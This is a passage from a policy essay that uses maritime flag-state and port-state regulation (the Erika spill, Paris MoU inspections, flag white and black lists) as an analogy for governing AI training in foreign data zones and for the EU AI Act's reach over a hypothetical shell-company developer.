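| Tern B, a shell company; B has no rules on training and no inspectors | Admits | Excludes | Excludes |
| A developer that residents of B own and run; B has no rules on training and no inspectors | Admits | Admits | Excludes |
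| Tern B, with a guarantee from its parent; B has rules on training, inspects the hub and enforces them | Admits | Excludes | Admits |

The last two customers show why the capacity test is better. The test based on ownership, staff and management admits an unsupervised developer and rejects a closely supervised one. But officials can often apply it from company records, whereas the capacity test requires them to judge another government's performance. A host could use company records to identify probable shells, then ask the guest state how it supervises them.

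### Who could refuse to apply the guest state's law

These tests would have no effect unless someone could act on a failure. At sea, the tribunal left other states with little more than a right to report. A treaty on data zones that only copied the words "genuine link" would probably be read the same way, and a government worried about Tern's training run could only write to B.

The host is in a much better position than Guinea was. The law of the sea gives every state the right to sail ships under its flag, but no general rule of international law entitles B to have its law applied in a building in H. B's law applies there only because H has agreed to it, so H could make its agreement conditional on any of the three tests without renegotiating the law of the sea.

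Refusal would also be less drastic than at sea, where it could leave a ship stateless. If H stopped applying B's law to Tern B, H's own law would apply again, because the hall is on H's territory. This would help only if H had rules on AI training, or could at least order the hub to stop serving Tern B.

H would have to know who its customers were to use this power, and a register like the one in the Saudi draft would not include that information. H could approve B's law for the sake of one respectable company and never learn that Tern B was also using it. H could get the information it needs by requiring providers to report which company controls each large customer and where that company's managers work.

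H might prefer not to ask, since Tern B pays for the chips and electricity. In that case both states are lax, H as the host and B as the guest. B could stop the arrangement by refusing to accept shell companies, or H could stop it by refusing to apply B's law to them.

Canada could regulate Tern without challenging the subsidiary's nationality, by passing a law that covers any training run controlled by a company managed from Canada, including runs through foreign subsidiaries. Tern's managers and engineers are in Toronto, where Canadian officials can question them and demand documents. But Canada could not send inspectors into the hub without H's consent, and it would have less power over Tern if the company moved its management abroad. Japan, as a market state, could refuse to accept B's certificate that someone had tested the model. A state that was neither Tern's home nor one of its markets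 would have less leverage, even if an attack using the model would endanger its people.

A treaty between host and guest states could allow challenges to a customer's link with its guest state. It would have to define the link, name the states that may challenge it and set out what happens if a challenge succeeds. For example, any party could report a suspected shell company to the guest state, which would have thirty days to show that it supervises the customer. If it could not, the host would have to apply its own law. Hosts would probably resist such a clause because customers want to know which law will govern their data for the length of a contract. Limiting challenges to very large training runs would leave most customers unaffected.

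## The Erika oil spill and weak flag-state enforcement

A small flag state can hire private surveyors instead of employing its own, provided it checks their work. Malta relied on such surveyors for the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker that broke in two in a storm off Brittany on 12 December 1999. Helicopters rescued all 26 crew members. About 19,800 tonnes of the ship's 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil spilled, according to the IOPC Funds (2013), the intergovernmental bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills. The *Erika* had valid safety certificates, and port inspectors and oil companies had visited it repeatedly.

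### The companies behind the ship

The *Erika* belonged to Tevere Shipping, a Maltese company controlled by two Liberian companies. In its *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, CPEM, the French commission that investigated the accident, said it could not establish with certainty who owned those two. An Italian firm, Panship, managed the ship and its maintenance, and an agency in Bombay recruited the Indian crew. Selmont, registered in the Bahamas but run from Switzerland, offered the ship for hire. The French oil group Total hired it for its last voyage, to deliver fuel to an Italian electricity company. CPEM considered this arrangement common for bulk cargo, but so complex that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what.

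Heavy fuel oil often travelled in old ships. The oil pollutes more than petrol or diesel but does not need such clean tanks. Forty-nine percent of the ships that the major European operators used for such cargoes were more than 20 years old. Freight rates were so low that an owner could break even only by cutting costs drastically, especially maintenance.

### What the inspectors saw

The Italian classification society RINA knew the hull best. In February 1998, before RINA would take over the ship from a competitor, its surveyor spent two days on board in Turkey. The surveyor found that parts of the main deck had lost 18 to 68 percent of their thickness, that frames were cracked, and that there was heavy corrosion in the ballast tanks, which hold seawater to steady a ship when it has little cargo. RINA required major repairs before it would accept the ship. A yard in Montenegro did the work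 that summer, a contractor measured the steel at about 7,000 points, and RINA gave the ship its highest class. CPEM thought 7,000 measurements were too few for a ship of that size.

Less than three weeks before the sinking, a RINA surveyor in Sicily noticed a corroded ladder and thinning steel under the deck in one of the ballast tanks. The surveyor did not measure the steel but asked for measurements and repairs by the end of January 2000, and RINA extended the ship's class certificates until then.

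Port inspectors examined the *Erika* eight times from 1996 and detained it twice. They noted corrosion in Rotterdam in 1997 and in Stavanger in 1998, but they never inspected the internal structure thoroughly, because the tanks are difficult to enter while a ship is loading or unloading. The inspectors in Stavanger recorded 11 deficiencies, and the Norwegian authorities asked for the ship to get priority at later inspections. In May 1999 Italian inspectors carried out what they called an extended inspection, but they checked only the certificates, and the ship then lost its priority.

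Oil companies carry out their own checks, called vetting, before they hire a tanker, and most of the large ones share their reports in a database. Their inspectors boarded the *Erika* seven times between November 1998 and December 1999. None of them examined the structure of the ballast tanks, and in their reports on the tanks they mostly repeated what the ship's masters had said. The companies still reached different decisions. Shell would admit the ship to its terminals but would not hire it because of its age. BP refused approval unless the owner corrected a list of defects, and noted in its report that steel in the ballast tanks had lost up to 26 percent of its thickness. Repsol accepted the ship without restriction, though its inspector came only after the *Erika* had unloaded Repsol's cargo. CPEM lists only one inspection by Total, in November 1998, and Total hired the ship four times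 in 1999.

### Why the hull failed

CPEM concluded that a crack opened in the wall between a starboard ballast tank and a cargo tank. The surrounding frames then weakened, and the sea tore off part of the ship's side about two hours before the hull broke. Pieces of the wreck showed that the original plating had lost more than 30 percent of its thickness. Some of the replacement deck plates were 12 millimetres thick instead of 16. Paint covered fairly deep pits in the steel, and the pilot who took the ship out of Dunkirk thought it looked several years younger than it was.

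RINA put more weight on how people handled the emergency. Its preliminary report attributed the loss to an initial crack that they misjudged and mishandled for 18 hours, according to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*. CPEM also criticised the master and Panship for failing to inform the French authorities properly, but thought nothing could have saved the ship by then. Malta's own investigators called corrosion a significant factor, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Erika*. RINA had an obvious interest in an explanation other than corrosion, which its surveyors were supposed to detect.

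### Surveys that the shipowner pays for

Both strict and lax flag states leave surveys to classification societies. The shipowner pays the same society to certify that the ship meets the society's own technical rules and to issue, on the flag state's behalf, the safety certificates that treaties require.

This creates a conflict of interest, because a society that demands expensive repairs may lose the customer to a competitor. The *Erika* had four societies in 24 years. Most of its sister ships also had structural problems, but the societies that surveyed them did not tell each other.

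But payment does not explain everything. RINA turned the *Erika* down at first, although it stood to gain a customer. In August 1999, after port inspectors had detained another ship managed by Panship, Malta asked RINA to audit the company. RINA found serious failings in Panship's safety management and advised Malta to suspend the company's safety-management certificate, but Malta did not act on this advice. CPEM thought a suspension might have changed what happened later, because Panship would have had to revise its procedures.

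The paid auditor had given a clear warning, and Malta, the flag state, ignored it. Malta was the lax party, whatever RINA had overlooked in the tanks. CPEM described inspections by flag states that delegate surveys to classification societies as little more than very occasional checks on the societies' surveyors. It recommended that these states acquire the legal and technical means to monitor the work.

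| Who inspected the *Erika* | Who paid | Last look inside the ballast tanks |
|---|---|---|
| RINA | Shipowner | November 1999, without measuring the steel |
| Service company acting for Malta | Shipowner | Unknown; CPEM did not receive the report on its May 1999 survey |
| Port inspectors | Port states | No thorough inspection |
| Oil companies' inspectors | Oil companies | No structural inspection |

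The inspectors whom the owner did not pay were the ones who never examined the tanks properly. Paying inspectors independently would have removed a conflict of interest, but it would not have led anyone to inspect the tanks properly.

### The French judgments

In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA, Total, the head of Panship and the man who controlled Tevere of polluting French waters through an accident at sea. An appeal court upheld the convictions in 2010, as did France's highest criminal court, the Cour de cassation (2012). The two men were fined €75,000 each and the two companies €375,000 each. The trial judges acquitted the defendants of endangering lives and did not hold the ship's master criminally liable.

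*Judicial Developments in the Erika Case* (La Mattina, 2016) reports that RINA was at fault for renewing the ship's class certificate in November 1999 despite notes about substantial corrosion in a ballast tank. Total was at fault for careless vetting. According to the CML CMI Database, which summarises maritime cases, the courts considered that an inspection under Total's own rules and deadlines would have revealed that the ship was unfit for the Atlantic in stormy periods.

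The ship had sunk outside French territorial waters, but the Cour de cassation held that France could prosecute because the damage was major. RINA claimed immunity because it had certified the ship on Malta's behalf. The trial court rejected this claim because RINA's work was a private service under a contract with the owner. The appeal court thought that RINA would normally have immunity but had waived it, partly by taking part in the proceedings, and the Cour de cassation upheld this decision. By the appeal court's reasoning, a surveyor paid by the owner could still be immune from foreign courts as the flag state's delegate.

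The American Bureau of Shipping also claimed immunity after the *Prestige*, a Bahamian-flagged tanker, sank off Spain in 2002. According to the CML CMI Database, it argued that the law of the sea did not settle whether a foreign state's delegate could be immune. The Cour de cassation (2019) dismissed its appeal.

The *Erika* fines totalled €900,000, but the damages were €203.8 million. According to the IOPC Funds, €165.4 million of this was for material losses, €34.1 million for non-material harm such as damage to reputation, and €4.3 million for harm to nature itself. An international convention directs oil pollution claims to the registered owner and limited the owner's liability in this case to about €12.8 million. It protects charterers and others who provide services for the ship unless they act recklessly. The Cour de cassation found that RINA had been reckless and overturned the appeal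 court's decision to exempt Total from damages. RINA had to pay €35.8 million under the appeal judgment, according to ITIC's *ERIKA* (2024).

La Mattina objects that the judges wanted more parties to pay and did not fully examine whether RINA's conduct had caused the sinking. But ITIC reports that court-appointed experts thought the corrosion had made the sinking inevitable and that RINA should have detected the corrosion in 1999. This answers much of the objection, though nobody can know whether the owner would have paid for proper repairs or found a more lenient classification society.

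RINA later faced similar criticism over the ferry *Boccaccio*, which sank off Egypt, killing about a thousand people. Three experts concluded that more effective certification would most likely have led to better management of the ship, according to *Negligenze del Rina. La perizia inguaia la multinazionale* (2026). They attributed the sinking itself mainly to ballast water that flooded the garage. These conclusions are expert opinion rather than a court judgment.

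### European rules and Malta's later record

The European Union responded with three packages of laws, usually called the *Erika* packages. Directive 2001/105 let the European Commission withdraw a classification society's right to work for member states if the society had a poor safety record. When a ship moved to a new society, the old one now had to hand over the ship's complete file, as CPEM had recommended.

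In 2002 the EU also adopted a timetable for phasing out single-hull tankers, which have only one layer of steel between the oil and the sea. After the *Prestige* sank, the EU brought the final date for most of these ships forward from 2015 to 2010 and banned them from carrying heavy oil to or from its ports. A second hull helps most in collisions and groundings, but it does not prevent corrosion, and surveyors must also inspect the spaces between the two hulls.

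Malta joined the EU in 2004 and had to apply these rules as a flag state. It now rates well in the International Chamber of Shipping's table of flag performance. The chamber, a shipowners' association, wants owners to press flag states for improvements (*Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2021/2022*), so a registry with a poor rating could lose customers. It is hard to say how much of Malta's good standing comes from EU law rather than from this pressure or port inspections.

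### Casualties and detentions by flag

*Flag states and safety* (Alderton and Winchester, 2002) examined whether open registries are more dangerous in general, using the Lloyd's casualty database for 1997 to 1999. It compared casualties relative to the size of each flag's fleet, averaged over the three years to reduce the effect of a single bad year. Flags of convenience had a worse record than either national flags or second registers. But they varied considerably, and the newer, faster-growing ones were the most likely to do badly. A new registry may have to accept ships that established registries would refuse.

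Nævestad (2016), who used four methods to study how flags affect safety, also found a higher risk under newer flags of convenience. He concluded that the flag is only one of several risk factors. For example, foreign-flagged ships often have multinational crews, and language misunderstandings can lead to unsafe situations.

Detention figures are harder to interpret because port inspectors choose ships partly by flag, so a flag with a bad reputation attracts more inspections. Standards also differ between port states. In a dataset of 183,000 inspections, differences in the probability of detention mainly reflected which port state was inspecting and how it treated deficiencies, not necessarily the ship's age, size, flag, class or owner. Detention rates also need not track accident rates. In the six years to about 2000, Canadian inspectors consistently found deficiencies on about half of the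 ships they inspected and detained about 11 percent. Yet the accident rate of foreign ships in Canadian waters fell by 51 percent between 1991 and 2000.

Comparing flags by their casualty rates can mislead even if the figures are accurate, because their fleets differ. Suppose old ships have a 3 percent chance of an accident each year and new ships 1 percent, under any flag. A registry with 80 percent old ships would have an accident rate of 2.6 percent, and one with 20 percent old ships would have a rate of 1.4 percent. The first would look almost twice as dangerous even if both supervised their ships equally well. WWF's *Accidents at sea* notes that some flags with high incident rates also register older vessels, and questions whether the states are really to blame. Differences in ship type and ownership cause the same problem, since tankers and ferries face different dangers and a careless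 owner may be careless under any flag.

Adjusting for age can also hide part of a registry's effect. If owners bring old ships to a registry because its standards are lax, its fleet is old partly because of that laxity. Age is also an imperfect measure of condition. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Flag State Table 2018* (2018) notes that condition ultimately depends on maintenance. Under-reporting may distort the comparison in the other direction, because some flags of convenience and small registries do not record deaths reliably.

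The evidence therefore gives more reason to distrust new, fast-growing registries than to distrust open registries in general. It does not show how much safer a particular ship would be if it changed flags but kept the same owner, crew and maintenance budget.

### Auditors for a guest state

State B, the imaginary guest state from the earlier example, could be in a similar position to Malta if it adopted rules on AI training but hired no technical staff. Tern B, the shell company training a model in a data zone under B's law, would choose and pay an auditor and send B the report. If the auditor demanded expensive new tests, Tern B could hire a more lenient auditor for its next model.

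B could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself and charging Tern B for the work. It could also require a dismissed auditor to pass its files to the next one. B would still need someone who could understand a bad report and had the authority to stop the training run. Malta received a clear warning about Panship and did nothing, and B would be just as lax if it filed a bad report and let the run continue. The auditor would also need access to the training records and the half-trained model, or it would know as little as the port inspectors who never examined the *Erika*'s tanks.

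RINA's surveyors could compare a steel plate's thickness with the original and with settled limits on wear. AI auditors have no equally settled limits for a model's dangerous abilities, so it would be harder to prove that an auditor had been negligent.

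## The Paris Memorandum and inspection by port states

In March 1978, two decades before the *Erika* spill, the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground on the coast of Brittany, broke into three parts and lost more than 220,000 tons of crude oil, about eleven times as much as the *Erika*. According to *History • Mission*, a page by the German flag administration, the steering gear had broken down, the crew was badly trained, and safety management and monitoring of the ship's condition were deficient. A flag state has to supervise all of these, so part of the failure was Liberia's. France had no part in supervising the ship, even though the oil came ashore on its beaches.

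The maritime authorities of eight North Sea states had just signed the Hague Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports. i-law dates it to 2 March 1978, two weeks before the wreck. It mainly covered living and working conditions on board. According to the Paris MoU, the organisation that replaced this arrangement, public outcry over the *Amoco Cadiz* led governments to negotiate a broader agreement that also covered safety and pollution. On 26 January 1982, fourteen European authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, which took effect that July. It listed seven international conventions for inspectors to enforce, according to a Paris MoU timeline (2021).

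The memorandum is an agreement between administrations and sets no standards of its own for ships. Officers apply existing conventions, using a port state's power over ships in its ports. An EU directive also requires member states to inspect ships. Twenty-seven authorities now take part, from Canada and most of coastal Europe. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022. Malta and Cyprus are members although both run open registries, so they inspect foreign ships in their ports while other states inspect theirs. Eight more regional agreements followed between 1993 and 2005, covering areas from Latin America to the Persian Gulf. The United States Coast Guard runs its own inspections.

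### How officers choose a ship

Under the original memorandum, each member had an inspection quota of 25 percent. A points system replaced the quota in 2011 (Dinis, Figueira and Teixeira, 2021, *A multiple criteria approach for ship risk classification*). Inspecting a sound ship had counted toward the quota as much as inspecting a dangerous one, but the points system directs officers to the ships most likely to be unsafe. According to the Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile*, the European Maritime Safety Agency runs the shared database, THETIS, which recalculates every ship's risk profile overnight.

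The points below come from the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* and a presentation by the UK P&I Club, a shipowners' insurer.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Chemical, gas or oil tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag on the black list, rated medium to high risk or worse | 2 |
| Flag on the black list, rated medium risk | 1 |
| Classification society with a low or very low rating | 1 |
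| Shipping company with a low or very low rating | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the previous 36 months | 1 |

A ship with five or more points is high risk. An oil tanker with a high-risk flag and a poorly rated classification society reaches five even if it is new and has never been detained. Other ships are standard risk unless they meet stricter conditions for low risk, which include flying the flag of a white-listed state that the International Maritime Organization has audited.

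According to the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, a high-risk ship is due for inspection five to six months after its last inspection in the region, a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months, and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36 months. Officers may inspect a ship during this window and must do so once it closes. Certain serious events, such as a collision on the way to port, make an inspection compulsory at any time.

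### From boarding to release

Officers normally arrive unannounced. They start with the certificates and other documents, and walk through the ship to judge its general condition. If they find nothing wrong, the inspection can end there.

Officers carry out a more detailed inspection if they have clear grounds for doubt, such as an expired certificate, a sailor's complaint about unpaid wages, or a crew that doesn't know how to launch a lifeboat. They can then test equipment and ask for a fire drill. High-risk ships get an expanded inspection, as do tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old. In these inspections, officers check a set list of areas even if nothing looks wrong.

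Officers record each fault as a deficiency and set a deadline for correcting it, which may be before departure, within two weeks or at the next port. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 51,797 deficiencies from 16,474 inspections in 2025. Officers found at least one deficiency in 60 percent of inspections. Fire safety accounted for about 17 percent of the deficiencies, more than any other area.

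Most deficiencies do not stop a ship from sailing, but officers detain a ship if its condition is clearly dangerous to the people on board or to the environment. They did so 688 times in 2025, in 4.18 percent of inspections. The rate was 6.8 percent for general cargo ships and 2.0 percent for container ships. A detained ship can leave once its owner has corrected the faults and paid the inspection costs, and an officer has checked the work. If the port has no suitable repair yard, officers can let the ship sail to one elsewhere.

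Members can also ban a ship from all their ports. They imposed 45 bans from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 for failing to go to the agreed repair yard and one for sailing away from a detention. Seven of the bans were on Panamanian-flagged ships and two were on Liberian-flagged ones. A first ban for repeated detentions lasts at least three months, and later ones last longer.

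### No more favourable treatment

A treaty does not normally bind a state that has not joined it, so a state could try to attract owners to its registry by staying out of expensive conventions. The memorandum's rule of "no more favourable treatment" makes this much less useful. Officers applying a convention hold ships from states outside it to the same standard as ships from states that have joined.

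The rule works because the owner chooses to send the ship into port, and the port state can set conditions for ships that come there. The flag state itself is still not bound by the convention. For example, the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 covers seafarers' wages, hours of rest, food and medical care. A flag state that has not joined it may have laws that let an owner pay the crew irregularly, but Dutch officers in Rotterdam will still check the ship against the convention.

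The owner may even face a longer inspection as a result. Ships from states that have joined the convention carry a labour certificate, which officers accept as evidence of compliance unless they have reason for doubt. Other ships have no such certificate, so officers look more closely at the actual conditions on board. In autumn 2024 the Paris MoU ran a campaign on wages and employment agreements, in which officers checked 3,863 ships and detained 30 for serious deficiencies in these areas.

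A port state can enforce a convention only if it has joined that convention itself, and no such convention exists for training AI models. Ship inspectors could enforce standards against reluctant registries because governments had already agreed on those standards at the International Maritime Organization and the International Labour Organization.

### Why a lenient port gains little

Ports compete for cargo. If one port state inspected ships thoroughly while its neighbours did not, owners of substandard ships could unload in a neighbouring country and send the cargo on by road. Each government would then have a reason to be lenient with foreign ships, even if all of them wanted safer ones.

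Common targets and shared records remove much of that reason. According to *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, each authority undertakes to inspect every top-priority ship that calls at its ports and to meet an annual commitment calculated for the whole region. Suppose an overdue ship calls at Antwerp and the Belgian officers let it go without inspecting it. When it reaches Hamburg, the database still lists it as overdue, and the German officers must inspect it. The owner has gained a few days, and Belgium has missed a target that the other members can check.

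The database also helps owners of sound ships. If the Belgian officers inspect the ship and find it sound, the Germans will normally leave it alone until its next inspection window opens, so a strict port places little burden on the owner. Dinis and colleagues point out that sharing information spares a ship needless inspections in several ports and helps authorities find persistent offenders.

However, the targets count inspections without measuring their quality. Even a superficial inspection restarts the interval before the next one, so a port could still attract ships in poor condition by having its officers board them and find nothing. The cursory Italian inspection of the *Erika* in May 1999 had much the same effect under the older system. Both the flag state and the port state were lax, and the port state's laxity affected every port the ship visited afterwards.

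The Paris MoU trains officers together to make inspections more consistent, and it publishes each ship's results. A public record makes unusual leniency easier to notice, though a port that detains few ships may be receiving better ones. The detention figures discussed in connection with the *Erika* suggest that standards have varied a good deal between port states.

### The white, grey and black lists

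Every year the Paris MoU also rates flag states by how often officers have detained their ships over the previous three years. Flags with a good record go on the white list and those with a bad one on the black list. The grey list is for flags in between. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives a formula for the two limits:

Black limit = *Np* + 0.5 + *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

White limit = *Np* − 0.5 − *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

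Here *N* is the number of inspections and *p* is the yardstick, a detention rate of 7 percent, so *Np* is the number of detentions expected from a flag that exactly matches the yardstick. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far that number typically varies by chance, and *z* is 1.645, for a certainty level of 95 percent. The 0.5 adjusts for detentions being whole numbers.

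For a flag with 1,000 inspections, *Np* is 70, and 1.645 × √(70 × 0.93) is about 13.3. The flag goes on the black list if it has more than about 84 detentions (70 + 0.5 + 13.3) and on the white list if it has fewer than about 56 (70 − 0.5 − 13.3).

Small fleets get wider margins because chance affects their detention rates more. With 100 inspections, the limits are about 12 and 2 detentions, so a flag with five detentions is on the grey list. A flag with 50 detentions in 1,000 inspections has the same 5 percent rate but is on the white list. The formula applies only to flags with at least 30 inspections in three years.

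The formula is still in use. The current lists of the Paris MoU (2026), valid from 1 July 2026 to 6 July 2027, put 40 flags on the white list, 19 on the grey and 10 on the black. The table shows the four open registries with the most inspections, along with Cameroon, which ranks last.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | White limit | Black limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
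| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | 229 | 280 | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | 331 | 392 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408 | 476 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4 | 15 | Black |

Liberia ranks 29th and Panama 36th. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"* reports that Panama had spent several years on the grey list and that its government had supported a purge of the registry. Panama's detention rate rose slightly, from 5.2 percent in 2024 to 5.4 percent in 2025, so the country presumably moved up partly because a worse year had dropped out of the three-year period.

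A flag can be on the white list and still have an above-average detention rate. The explanatory note describes white flags as significantly better than average, but the formula compares them with the 7 percent yardstick, and the actual average is about 4 percent. In 2025, detention rates were above average for Panama (5.4 percent) and Liberia (4.7 percent) but below average for Malta and the Marshall Islands, so the figures do not support a general conclusion about open registries.

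This will probably change in July 2027, when the Paris MoU plans to introduce new methods for rating flags and classification societies. The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes the method for classification societies as consistent with the one for flags. A society will get the top rating only if its detention rate is below the overall average, and the lowest rating if its rate is at least twice the average. If the same thresholds apply to flags, Panama and Liberia would both be in the middle category on their current figures.

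Port states cannot order a flag state such as Panama to supervise its fleet, but their ratings give registries a commercial reason to improve. A ship under a flag outside the white list cannot qualify as low risk, however well its owner maintains it, so a registry that accepts many bad ships makes its flag less useful to its good customers. Panama's officials promoted the country's return to the white list as evidence of high standards.

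### Evidence that inspections work

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of inspections is *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008). They used 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. A ship's age, type and flag were significant predictors in their statistical models. When they examined 874 repeat inspections, they found that the number of reported deficiencies fell by 63 percent at the next inspection.

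This is a large drop, but part of it may have other causes. A ship with an unusually bad first result will often do better next time by chance. The repeat inspections also leave out ships that did not come back, and owners who expected trouble had a reason to send their ships elsewhere. Owners can also fix the faults an inspector lists without changing how they maintain their ships. The result is good evidence that owners respond to inspections, but weaker evidence that the ships had fewer accidents.

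Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, examined the types of deficiencies found in 42,000 inspections by 18 members of the Indian Ocean agreement from 2002 to 2009, and how these changed between successive inspections. They credit port-state control with a major role in the general decline in accidents over the preceding decade. Counts of deficiencies cannot support a claim this strong, because shipbuilding, navigation equipment and the rules themselves changed over the same period.

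Past deficiencies seem to help predict which ships will have incidents. *Exploring Key Factors for Long-Term Vessel Incident Risk Prediction* (2024) used a statistical model to estimate ships' risk of incidents from data that included past deficiencies, past incidents and distance sailed. A history of many deficiencies contributed significantly to a prediction of high risk. Inspectors are therefore apparently finding faults that contribute to incidents, or at least faults that are common on badly run ships. The model does not show how many incidents an inspection prevents.

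The detention rate is a poor measure of success. It was 4.27 percent in 2022, fell below 4 percent in 2023 and then rose for two years, to 4.18 percent in 2025. The Paris MoU is concerned that standards may be slipping, although its analysis of deficiencies did not identify one area as the main cause. A higher rate could also mean that officers had become stricter or better at choosing ships. To measure how inspections affect safety, researchers would need to compare accidents among similar ships that had and had not been inspected, which is difficult because officers choose the riskier ones.

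### Changing region or flag

An owner can avoid European inspectors by trading elsewhere. A ban under the Paris Memorandum covers its members' ports, and its inspection intervals run only from a ship's last inspection in the region. Other regional agreements have their own officers and priorities. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* records 35,546 inspections in 2025, the most in that organisation's history, and a falling detention rate. The detention rate in the Black Sea rose to 9.07 percent of ships inspected, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

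These figures do not show how many bad ships moved from one region to another. The Black Sea may have an older fleet, and its rate counts ships rather than inspections. But the incentive to move them is clear enough, and the regional organisations have been sharing more information partly to reduce it. Ships that trade between Europe and Asia meet inspectors at both ends, but the owner of an old ship on a local route elsewhere may never have to deal with the Paris MoU.

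Changing flags can also reduce the number of inspections. For example, an oil tanker might score two points for its type, two for a high-risk flag and one for its classification society. If a registry on the white list accepts it, its score falls from five to three and it becomes standard risk. Its next inspection is then due after 10 to 12 months instead of five or six, even if it has had no repairs.

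A new or very small registry can offer some of the same benefit. A flag with fewer than 30 inspections in three years is on none of the lists, so its ships get no points for their flag. Georgia, for example, has too few inspections for a rating, even though officers detained ships in two of the four inspections they carried out on Georgian-flagged ships in 2025. Its ships cannot qualify as low risk either, so the registry would appeal more to owners leaving a black-listed flag than to those with good ships.

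The points system limits this tactic by rating the ship and its company as well as the flag. Past detentions still count after a change of flag, and a company's poor record adds two points to each of its ships. If the same tanker belonged to a badly rated company, changing its flag would lower its score from seven points to five, so it would remain high risk. An owner could then set up a new company to manage the ship, and officers would have to find out who was really running it.

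Dinis and colleagues object more generally that the points the system adds up do not properly measure each factor's relative importance. An inspection system could distinguish more finely between ships, but owners can calculate a simple sum themselves and see what they would need to improve.

### What inspection depends on

Port-state control depends on ships having to come within the inspectors' reach. Cargo ships have to enter ports, and Europe is too large a market for many owners to give up. Ships that only pass along the coast, including some tankers with false or doubtful flags, fall outside the regular inspection system.

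Officers must also be able to recognise a defect during a fairly short visit, so a port state can make up for a lax flag state only when the defects are ones its inspectors can detect. Faulty fire doors, dirty engine rooms and problems with seafarers' employment agreements were among the most common deficiencies in 2025, and officers could find these by looking around and reading documents. The corroded steel inside the *Erika*'s ballast tanks was much harder to find.

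Finally, detention has to cost the owner something. *The Inspection Iceberg*, by RightShip, a company that sells risk assessments of ships, puts the average loss at 5.6 days per detention in 2025. A ship that earns $20,000 a day would lose $112,000, before repairs. At the Paris MoU's average detention rate, the expected loss would be about $4,700 per inspection. For ships under the Cameroonian flag, which officers detained in 34 percent of inspections that year, it would be about $38,000.

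An owner can avoid much of this cost by maintaining the ship and choosing a better open registry, and still save on crews and tax. For SeaLand those savings could be millions of dollars a year per ship, far more than the expected cost of detention. Port-state control therefore gives owners a reason to leave the worst registries but little reason to return to their own country's flag.

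## EU market rules and US chip licences as counterparts to port inspection

Unlike a ship, a model trained in a data zone never has to enter a port, because customers can use it over a network. But its developer still needs customers, chips and usually a company to run the data centre, and each gives an outside state leverage over the developer. The European Union controls access to a large market, the United States controls exports of the most advanced chips, and the home state of the data centre's operator can give that company orders even when it works abroad.

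### The reach of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to every provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

Suppose Tern, the Canadian developer, uses its shell subsidiary Tern B to train a model in a data hall in host state H under the law of guest state B. Tern B then sells access to the model to hospitals in Belgium. B's law still governs the hall, but the AI Act now applies to the model and its provider. This resembles the port inspectors' rule of "no more favourable treatment", because B's lax law does not exempt Tern in Belgium. However, port inspectors apply international conventions, whereas the EU applies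 its own rules.

According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of how a provider can enter the EU market include offering a model through a cloud service, a public repository, a website chatbot or an API (an interface that lets other software use the model). Offering the model for free also counts if done in the course of a commercial activity.

All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act classifies the most capable models as posing "systemic risk". According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), their providers must also test them for weaknesses and possible misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

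### The Commission's powers

The duties began to apply in August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office.

The AI Office can start by requesting information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. Port officers also start with documents, but ships come due for inspection at set intervals, while the AI Act sets no timetable for evaluating models.

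Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can demand the source code and weights of a model it is evaluating, and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. It can also appoint outside experts, and must consider whether they have had a contract with the provider or one of its competitors in at least the previous twelve months. In shipping, RINA was working for the shipowner when it certified the *Erika*.

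Evaluators with the weights could learn far more about a model than port inspectors learned about the *Erika*'s ballast tanks. They might still learn little about how Tern trained it. The rules mention the infrastructure that hosts a model, but Tern could train in H and serve its Belgian customers from a data centre in Ireland. The Commission could not send anyone into the hall in H without H's consent, though it could ask Tern B for records and penalise it for withholding them.

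According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, without first opening formal proceedings, if it provisionally finds that the provider has broken the law. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million.

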